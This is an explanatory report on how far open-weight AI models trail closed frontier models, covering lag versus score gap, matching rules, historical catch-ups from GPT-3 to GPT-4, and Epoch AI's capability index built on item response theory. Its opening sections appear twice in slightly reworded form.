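# How far open-weight AI models lag behind closed frontier models

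## What it means for a model to be months behind

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and other people can use the model only through a service. The best closed models have usually been stronger than the best open-weight ones, and researchers often express the difference as the number of months open-weight models are behind. Published figures range from about two months to more than a year, partly because "behind" can mean several things.

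### Open-weight and closed models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. This is one reason governments want to know how long the lag is. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates AI models, describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

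The labels "open-weight" and "closed" apply to individual models, because one company can release both kinds. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, on 5 August 2025, and its closed flagship GPT-5 two days later. The Chinese technology company Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open source software comes with the code needed to change it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published an equivalent for AI. It requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the result.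 Few models meet this standard. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested the definition, the research models Pythia and OLMo met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Some critics think even this standard is too lax, because it accepts a description of the data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists this point as still contested. Only the weights matter for measuring the lag, because a tester needs nothing else from the developer's training process to run the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts Llama 3.1-405B as open-weight even though its licence restricts use.

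### The frontier as a staircase

Researchers need a common measure to say that one model has caught up with another. Usually this is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one that tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Other measures combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's own, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to it.

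The closed frontier is the best score any closed model has reached by a given date. On a chart, it stays flat until somebody releases a better model, then jumps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153 on the ECI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, but it scores 150, so the frontier did not move. The open frontier is the same measure for open-weight models, and most releases leave it unchanged too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the programmer yaroslavvb, tracked 324 open-weight models, and only 23 of them beat every earlier open-weight model.

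The frontier is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses nearly the same definition to check whether academic papers tested outdated models.

An open-weight model can beat a well-known closed model and still trail the closed frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the May 2025 version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outscored Claude Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Opus 4 had come out six days earlier, so comparing these two models alone would suggest a lag of less than a week. But OpenAI's o3, available since April, scored higher than both on the ECI.

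Published lags also leave out models that nobody outside a laboratory can use. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so open-weight models may be further behind the best systems in existence than any published lag suggests. An open-weight model's lag should be measured to the day its weights can be downloaded, which may be later than the day the model is first offered. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, offered its model Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, and AISI waited until the weights were out to test it as an open-weight model.

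### Lag and score gap

On a chart with running-best lines for closed and open-weight models, you can measure the distance between the lines in two ways. The lag is the horizontal distance, which is the time between the closed frontier reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the vertical distance, which is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots both lines on the ECI and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between them.

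A score gap can't be converted directly into a lag in months, because the closed frontier rises unevenly and several companies take turns raising it. The same number of points can take three months in one year and nine in another. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so using its release dates to convert the 8 points into time would give about double the measured lag.

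The score gap also depends on the scale, so a nine-point gap on one index may not be comparable to a nine-point gap on another. Months are at least the same unit everywhere, which is probably why the lag gets more attention.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that closed models score 100 on a benchmark on 1 January, then jump to 120 on 1 July and to 140 on the next 1 January. On 1 November, a developer releases an open-weight model that scores 118, give or take 3 points. How many months behind is it?

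If the open-weight model's score of 118 is treated as exact, its lag on release day is 4 months, because the closed frontier passed that level on 1 July, when it jumped from 100 to 120. But the error is 3 points, so the benchmark cannot reliably distinguish 118 from 120. A tester who ignores differences within the error will say that the open-weight model has matched the best closed model of the day and that its lag is zero.

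A study's matching rule is the test it uses to decide whether an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier closed one. Here, the same scores give a lag of 4 months under a strict rule and no lag under a lenient one.

By 1 March, no better open-weight model has appeared, but the closed frontier has moved to 140, which is far outside the error. Under the strict rule, the lag is 8 months, counting from 1 July, when closed models first passed 118. Under the lenient rule, the lag is 2 months, counting from 1 January, when the closed models' lead first exceeded the error.

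| Date | Closed frontier | Open frontier | Score gap | Lag, strict rule | Lag, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | 120 | 118 | 2 | 4 months | 0 |
| 31 December | 120 | 118 | 2 | 6 months | 0 |
| 1 January | 140 | 118 | 22 | 6 months | 0 |
| 1 March | 140 | 118 | 22 | 8 months | 2 months |

The middle rows show why lag and score gap need separate names. Through November and December, the score gap stays at 2 points while the strict lag grows by two months. On 1 January, the score gap rises to 22 points, while the strict lag grows by one day.

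Both kinds of rule are in use. The strict one, used by yaroslavvb, finds the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model. Epoch AI uses a lenient one. It re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled data and accepts a match if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the runs. Its average lag for early 2026 is four months, but would be six if it required a strictly higher score. A real case similar to the invented tie occurred in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 on the ECI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, scored 130. Epoch AI rated the two on par.

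Studies that agree on what counts as a match can still measure the lag from different dates. AISI pairs an open-weight model with a closed model that performs comparably and reports the time between their release dates. In the example, it would pair the 118 with the 120 and report 4 months, because the matched model came out on 1 July. Epoch AI's 2026 method, given the same tie, would report zero, because nothing better than the matched model existed yet on 1 November. I would not call either method a mistake.

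## What it means for a model to be months behind

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the list and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for others to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets other people use the model only through a service. The best closed models have usually been stronger than the best open-weight ones, and researchers often express the difference as the number of months that open-weight models are behind. Published figures range from about two months to more than a year, partly because "behind" can mean several things.

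### Open-weight and closed models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing its weights, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. This is one reason governments want to know the size of the lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders who can already use the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

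The terms "open-weight" and "closed" describe individual models, and one company can release both kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI under both. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, on 5 August 2025, and its closed flagship, GPT-5, two days later. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through a service.

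Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, has published an equivalent for AI. It requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested the definition, the research models Pythia and OLMo met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the definition asks for. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that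 the definition remains contested because it accepts information about the data in place of the data. The weights are what matter for measuring the lag, since a tester can run the model without knowing how its developer trained it. Epoch AI counts Llama 3.1-405B as open-weight even though its licence restricts use.

### The frontier as a staircase

To say that one model has caught up with another, researchers need a common measure, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. One example, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. Scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Other measures combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to it.

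The closed frontier is the best score that any closed model has reached by a given date. On a chart, it stays flat until someone releases a better model, then jumps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153 on the ECI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, but it scores 150, so the frontier did not move. The open frontier is the same measure for open-weight models, and most releases don't raise it either. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) tracked 324 open-weight models, and only 23 of them beat every open-weight model before them.

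The frontier is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses nearly the same definition to check whether academic papers test outdated models.

An open-weight model can beat a well-known closed model and still trail the closed frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 outscored Claude Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. That version came out six days after Opus 4, so comparing only those two models would suggest a lag of less than a week. But OpenAI's o3, available since April, scored higher than both on the ECI.

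Models that nobody outside a laboratory can use do not count either. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so open-weight models may trail the best systems in existence by more than any published lag. An open-weight model can also be announced before people can download it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, and AISI waited for the weights before testing it. The lag should be measured up to the day when people can download the weights.

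### Lag and score gap

With both staircases on one chart, we can measure the distance between them horizontally or vertically. The horizontal distance is the lag, the time between the closed frontier reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it. The vertical distance is the score gap, the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the two running-best lines on the ECI and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between them.

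A lag in months and a gap in score can't be converted into each other. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so using its release dates to convert the 8 points into time would give about double the measured lag. Several companies take turns pushing up the closed frontier, and it rises unevenly, so the same number of points can take a few months at one time and much longer at another.

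The score gap also depends on the scale, so a nine-point gap on one index may not be comparable to a nine-point gap on another. Months are the same unit everywhere, which is probably why the lag gets more attention.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose closed models score 100 on a benchmark on 1 January, 120 on 1 July and 140 on the following 1 January. On 1 November, a developer releases an open-weight model that scores 118, give or take 3 points. How many months behind is it?

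If the score of 118 is exact, the open-weight model's lag on release day is 4 months, because the closed frontier reached that level on 1 July, when it jumped from 100 to 120. But the error is 3 points, so the benchmark is too imprecise to separate a 118 from a 120. A tester who treats scores within the error as equal will conclude that the open-weight model matches the best closed model of the day and that its lag is zero.

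A study's matching rule is the test it uses to decide whether an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier closed one. Here, the same scores give a lag of 4 months under a strict rule and no lag under a lenient one.

On 1 March, the best open-weight model is still the same, but the closed frontier has moved to 140, which is far outside the error. Under the strict rule the lag is 8 months, counting from 1 July, when closed models first passed 118. Under the lenient rule the lag is 2 months, counting from 1 January, when their lead first exceeded the error.

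| Date | Closed frontier | Open frontier | Score gap | Lag, strict rule | Lag, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | 120 | 118 | 2 | 4 months | 0 |
| 31 December | 120 | 118 | 2 | 6 months | 0 |
| 1 January | 140 | 118 | 22 | 6 months | 0 |
| 1 March | 140 | 118 | 22 | 8 months | 2 months |

The middle rows show why lag and score gap need separate names. Through November and December, the score gap stays at 2 points while the strict lag grows by two months. On 1 January, the score gap jumps from 2 points to 22, but the strict lag grows by only one day.

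Researchers use both kinds of rule. yaroslavvb applies the strict one, finding the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model. Epoch AI applies a lenient one. It re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled data and accepts a match if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the runs. Its average lag for early 2026 is four months, but it would be six if Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score. The invented tie also has a real counterpart. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 on the ECI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, scored 130, and Epoch AI rated the two on par.

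Studies that agree on what counts as a match can still measure the lag from different dates. AISI pairs an open-weight model with a closed model that performs comparably and counts the time between their release dates. In the example, this pairs the 118 with the 120, released on 1 July, and gives a lag of 4 months. Epoch AI's 2026 method gives zero for the same tie, because on 1 November no closed model was clearly better. Both figures are valid, but AISI's is the time it took to match a particular model, and Epoch AI's is the time since closed models pulled ahead.

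### Release days and ordinary days

The same open-weight model can be 4 months behind on 1 November and 8 months behind on 1 March, so a published lag needs a date. In June 2026 yaroslavvb put the lag of the "best open today" at 3.4 months, because GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had just matched GPT-5.4. That was the lag on release day, and it would have grown by a day every day until another open-weight model beat GLM-5.2. The figure also doesn't measure the distance to the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 9 points higher on the same index.

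The average lag also depends on whether it is taken over days or over releases. In the example, the strict lag climbs steadily from 4 months on 1 November to 8 months on 1 March, so its average over days is 6 months. Its average over releases is 4 months, since there is only one release. Suppose a second open-weight model arrives on 1 March with a score of 130. Closed models passed 130 on 1 January, so the new model's lag is 2 months, and the average over the two releases falls to 3 months, half the average over the days between them.

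Averaging the lag over open releases gives a systematically lower figure than averaging it over days. Under a strict rule, the lag is always at a low point on the day of a record-breaking open release, so an average over releases samples only the low points. That average is a fair measure of how quickly open-weight developers respond to closed ones. An average over days is closer to the lag faced by a user who needs the best downloadable model on an ordinary day. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate averages over days. Its October 2025 estimate averaged over score levels, which gives each point on the scale the same weight regardless of how long the open frontier stayed there.

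Score gaps fluctuate in the same way. Mozilla put the gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8, and said the gap "resets every release cycle".

### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these figures measure how long ago closed models first reached the level open-weight models have now. People who worry about misuse, or who plan to build a business on open-weight models, mostly want to know when open-weight models will reach the level of today's closed models.

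On 1 March in the example, the forward-looking question is when an open-weight model will score 140. Closed models reached that score two months earlier and no open-weight model has matched it, so the wait will be longer than two months. It could be three months or thirty, and the scores so far don't show which. The answer comes only later. Someone who asked on 1 July when open-weight models would match the closed models' new score of 120 had to wait until at least 1 November. A lenient tester would have reported 4 months then, while a strict tester would have waited for the open-weight score of 130 on 1 March and reported 8.

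Averaging only the waits that have already ended doesn't help either. That average leaves out any score that nobody has matched yet, such as the 140, so it misses the slowest cases and is too short.

A four-month lag implies that today's best closed model will have an open-weight equal in four months only if open-weight developers match the latest closed models as quickly as they matched earlier ones. AISI infers from its backward-looking figures that defenders have a short time to prepare. It also cautions that the figures do not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The table above shows why this caution is right. A 20-point jump on 1 January added one day to the strict lag, whether the next open-weight developer would need a month or two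 years to match it.

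## Matching scores one benchmark at a time, 2020 to 2024

The earliest estimates measured the lag separately on each benchmark. Epoch AI made the first systematic estimate of this kind in a November 2024 report led by Ben Cottier, which put the lag at about a year. Later work has replaced both the figure and the method, but people still quote the figure.

### Epoch AI's report of November 2024

Cottier's team analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, Time magazine reported. They measured one lag by comparing the top models on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and another by comparing the computing power used in training. Cottier said the best open model of late 2024 performed about as well as closed models had a year earlier.

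Results on individual tests varied much more. Epoch AI later said the lag ranged from 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions, to 20 months on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. *Beyond the Binary* gives the report's range as 5 to 22 months.

Part of that spread probably comes from the age of the tests. MMLU dates from 2020, so its scores include years when open-weight releases were rare. GPQA appeared in late 2023, and the oldest model in Epoch AI's published GPQA scores is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The lag on GPQA may therefore be short because open-weight developers had become faster by 2024, rather than because they find it easier to catch up on science questions than on general knowledge. Scores from two tests covering different periods are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

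"Hundreds of models" also probably overstates the benchmark evidence. In its *2024 Impact Report*, Epoch AI counted more than 1,200 AI models added to its database that year and about 130 benchmark evaluations. Models without comparable test scores can't help show when open models matched closed ones.

Cottier's team, like AISI, saw the lag as time to prepare. Elizabeth Seger, of the British think tank Demos, told Time that if the gap widened, regulators could worry less about open models, since dangerous abilities would show up first in closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If it narrowed, they would have to think about regulating open models, which have no central body to regulate. For that decision, whether the lag is growing or shrinking matters as much as its size, and a single average of about a year doesn't show the trend.

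### GPT-3 and the models of 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release its weights. Open models of that size took about two years to arrive. In May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters, and Meta's researchers described it as comparable to GPT-3. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, came out in July 2022 from BigScience, a large research collaboration that the company Hugging Face coordinated.

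Counting from May 2020, OPT-175B came 24 months after GPT-3 and BLOOM came 26 months after it, but both figures depend on what counts as a release. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for them, while anyone could download BLOOM, so BLOOM is the safer end point. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. Counting from when the general public could use GPT-3, BLOOM was only eight months behind.

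These models were built to match GPT-3's size, but models of the same size can score differently on the same test. By the summer of 2022, OpenAI had also moved on to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. So BLOOM arrived two years after GPT-3 and was still behind what OpenAI then offered.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no open-weight model came close to it for the rest of that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that July, "the first open model that approached the frontier", but the GPQA Diamond scores don't clearly show this. In Epoch AI's tests, Llama 2 70B scored 25%, the expected score from guessing on a test with four options per question. GPT-4 scored 33%, not far above that.

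Open-weight models did better against GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* surveyed the field in November 2023 and reported a wide belief that open models trailed closed ones, although the best of them already beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on some standard benchmarks. The gap varied by benchmark. In Epoch AI's tests, Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023, scored 29% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 30%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, Mixtral scored 7%, about half the 15% scored by the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

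The lag behind GPT-4 is usually measured to the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, which gives the 16 months that Time cited from Cottier's report. Epoch AI names Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of that year, as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. But on individual benchmarks, open-weight models matched GPT-4 at various dates. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, dated several of these matches in *Open and Closed* (2026), and Epoch AI's scores give another.

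| Test | Open-weight model | Months after GPT-4 | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | Llama | 13 | RedMonk |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama | 13 | RedMonk |
| GPQA Diamond | Mixtral 8x22B | 13 | Epoch AI |
| Overall judgement | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | Time, on Cottier's report |
| MMLU | Qwen | 18 | RedMonk |

For GPQA, the table counts from the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but Epoch AI tested the June 2023 version. Mixtral 8x22B tied that version at 33% in April 2024, and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 38% a day later. Both also slightly outscored GPT-4 on MATH Level 5, with 23% and 22% against 21%. On three sets of scores, which two organisations compiled separately, open-weight models therefore first matched GPT-4 in about April 2024, three months before the model usually credited with doing so first.

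Llama 3.1 405B ended a 16-month wait for an open model that matched GPT-4, and it was well beyond GPT-4 when it came out. It scored 51% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH Level 5. Under the strict matching rule, it trailed closed models by 33 days on GPQA Diamond, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first to score that high, and by 71 days on MATH Level 5, where GPT-4o was the first.

The two numbers don't conflict, because they measure the lag at different levels. Closed models reached GPT-4's level in March 2023, and open-weight developers took more than a year to get there. Closed models then improved fairly slowly for a year, so once Meta had built a model big enough to pass GPT-4, that model also passed most of GPT-4's successors. The lag on GPQA Diamond then grew again. Among the models in Epoch AI's table, the best open score was still 51% when Cottier's report appeared in early November,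 and closed models had first passed that score four and a half months earlier. That is not far from the 6 months the report gave for this test.

### o1, Phi-4 and the February 2025 update

After the report, Epoch AI kept a running comparison on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, which Jean-Stanislas Denain last updated on 7 February 2025. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, outscored the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on MATH Level 5.

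In Epoch AI's table, the gap between the best closed and open scores on MATH Level 5 grew from 2 points to 35 in one day. On 11 September 2024 the best closed score was 48%, from GPT-4o, and the best open score was 46%, from DeepSeek-V2.5. The next day OpenAI released an early version of o1 and a smaller model, o1-mini, which scored 81%. A week later Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 58%. No closed model in the table had scored that high before o1, so under the strict rule the new open model was one week behind, although it scored 23 points below o1-mini. The one-week lag made the race look nearly level, but closed developers had found a new way to train models that open-weight developers had not yet shown they could use.

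DeepSeek narrowed the gap in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model. Epoch AI noted that R1 was only 2 points behind the best model on MATH Level 5, by then OpenAI's o3-mini. Time had suggested in November that Meta's next model, Llama 4, might shrink the gap, but DeepSeek did so before Llama 4 was released. Some of the narrowing may come from the test. A model that scores 81% can gain at most 19 points, so the leading scores on MATH Level 5 were bound to converge soon, whatever the real difference between the models. Still, R1 reached the top group about four months after o1 first appeared, while open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

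### Weaknesses of single benchmarks

Most of the scores available to researchers came from the models' developers. RedMonk points out that developers testing their own models choose the prompt, the number of attempts and the scaffold (the software around the model that feeds it the task), any of which can change the score. Two models' identical published scores may therefore come from rather different tests.

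Epoch AI dealt with part of this by running the tests itself, with the same prompt for every model on a given benchmark, but other problems remain. The prompt for GPQA Diamond required the model to end with its answer in a set format, and Epoch AI recorded 6% for Yi-1.5-34B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Random guessing would score about 25%. Most likely, the model often failed to use the required format, which a developer testing its own model would have noticed and fixed. Epoch AI also ran Llama 3.1 405B's two tests on different hosting companies' servers, at different settings for how much randomness goes into the answers. The match is dated to April 2024 because GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B tied at 33%, but each score has a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so either model could have scored higher by chance.

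Models also max out old tests. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was a serious test when ChatGPT appeared. RedMonk counts it as effectively solved 16 months after GPT-3.5's first score, and by late 2024 DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet both scored about 96%. At that point the measured lag is zero, even if the two models differ on harder work. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI made the same complaint about reasoning tests in general and added that many were contaminated, meaning that test questions or answers had ended up in a model's training data. Contamination could raise or lower the measured lag, depending on whose models had seen more of the answers.

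Measuring the lag over several years requires old benchmarks, because only those have scores from both GPT-4 and its later rivals, and models have saturated them. RedMonk left out newer, harder tests for this reason. It found that open-weight models took at most 7 months to match GPT-4o on its saturated benchmarks, compared with 13 to 18 months for GPT-4, and concluded that the cycle was getting shorter. That may be right, but GPT-4o came out a year after GPT-4, when scores on these tests were already closer to the maximum, and a model near the maximum is easier to match.

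Missing scores can instead make the lag look longer than it is. On the original MATH test, RedMonk found the best open models at 83% and the best closed ones at around 90%, but suspected that part of the gap existed because developers of newer models had switched to reporting other tests. An open-weight model may have reached 90% without anyone publishing the score, and the measured lag would then keep growing.

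The last weakness is the small number of events. The GPT-3 comparison uses only two open models from 2020 to 2022, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and the 16-month figure for GPT-4 depends on a single release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If Meta had held that model back for three more months to polish it, the published lag would have been 19 months, without any difference in what open-weight developers knew how to do. Two catch-ups are also too few to establish a trend, even though the lag fell from about two years for GPT-3 to 16 months for GPT-4. More data has become available since then. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models, and of organisations making them, has grown faster than the number of closed ones.

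Epoch AI has since moved to the ECI, on which it put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still gives the earlier method's figure of about one year, in the caption to a chart of ECI scores.

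## Lag on a single capability index

In 2024, Epoch AI found lags of 6 to 20 months on separate benchmarks. Researchers now usually measure the lag on an index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the main indexes the lag has recently been a few months, but the same model's lag can differ greatly from one index to another.

### Why researchers merge benchmarks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so almost no single benchmark can rank both GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) against their rivals.

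Averaging each model's scores doesn't make the models comparable, because they take different tests. An older model might average 90% on the tests of 2023 and a newer one 60% on the tests of 2026 only because the 2023 tests were easier.

Running all historical models on the same tests doesn't work well either. SemiAnalysis calls this a mistake because every benchmark is a product of its era. Researchers need a way to work out how hard each test is and to give more credit for doing well on the hard ones. The usual solution comes from educational testing, since schools have the same problem when they compare students who took different exams.

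### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 27% at one unit below. At four units above it is 98%, and at six it is 99.8%. A question that easy hardly distinguishes test-takers at those last two levels, which is what happens when models saturate a benchmark.

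The formula also makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as another model took both. Here is an invented example with three models and two tests.

| Model | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken |
| B | not taken | 73% |
| C | 88% | 50% |

A and B have the same score, but on different tests. C took both tests, so its scores show how much harder one is than the other. C scored 88% on X, which puts its ability two units above X's difficulty, and 50% on Y, which puts its ability level with Y's difficulty. Y is therefore two units harder than X. A's ability is one unit above X's difficulty and B's is one unit above Y's, so B is two units more capable than A. The formula also predicts that A would score 27% on Y.

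This calculation depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores the same, so whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point and the size of its units.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as one exam question and uses a model's percentage score in place of the chance of a right answer. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index, linked by models tested on several of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The statistical fit therefore has to estimate capability and difficulty together.

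Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current formula, which adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI illustrates it with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
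| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range of ability. For two models 8 ECI points apart, one 4 points above the difficulty of these benchmarks and the other 4 points below, the formula gives expected scores of about 58% and 42% on WeirdML and about 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI.

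Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, so the fit allows for noise. It assumes that a benchmark's scores vary most around 50% and less near 0% or 100%. For example, if the typical error is 10 percentage points at 50%, it is 6 points at 90%. Epoch AI estimates the noise separately for each benchmark because some are noisier than others.

The fit uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, developer or training compute, so it cannot build in an assumption that open-weight models come later or are weaker. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near the ends of the curve give little information. This rule affects the measured lag, since a new open-weight model can be available for weeks before it has enough scores.

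On this scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

Merging everything into one number assumes that models differ mainly along one line, from less to more capable, which is only roughly true. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Since the order of two models can change with the subject, the lag between them can too. On the cybersecurity version, Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

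Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, funded the research behind the index, and its researchers took part, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The company makes both closed models (Gemini) and open-weight ones (Gemma), so it has no obvious reason to want a long or a short lag.

### Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI first used the ECI to estimate the lag, covering the period since January 2023. It plotted the best score to date for open-weight models and for all models, then measured the time between the two lines at each score both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, reported as three in the headline.

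The matching rule was lenient. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag had a wide 90% confidence interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was also uncertain, at 7 points with an interval of 0 to 14.

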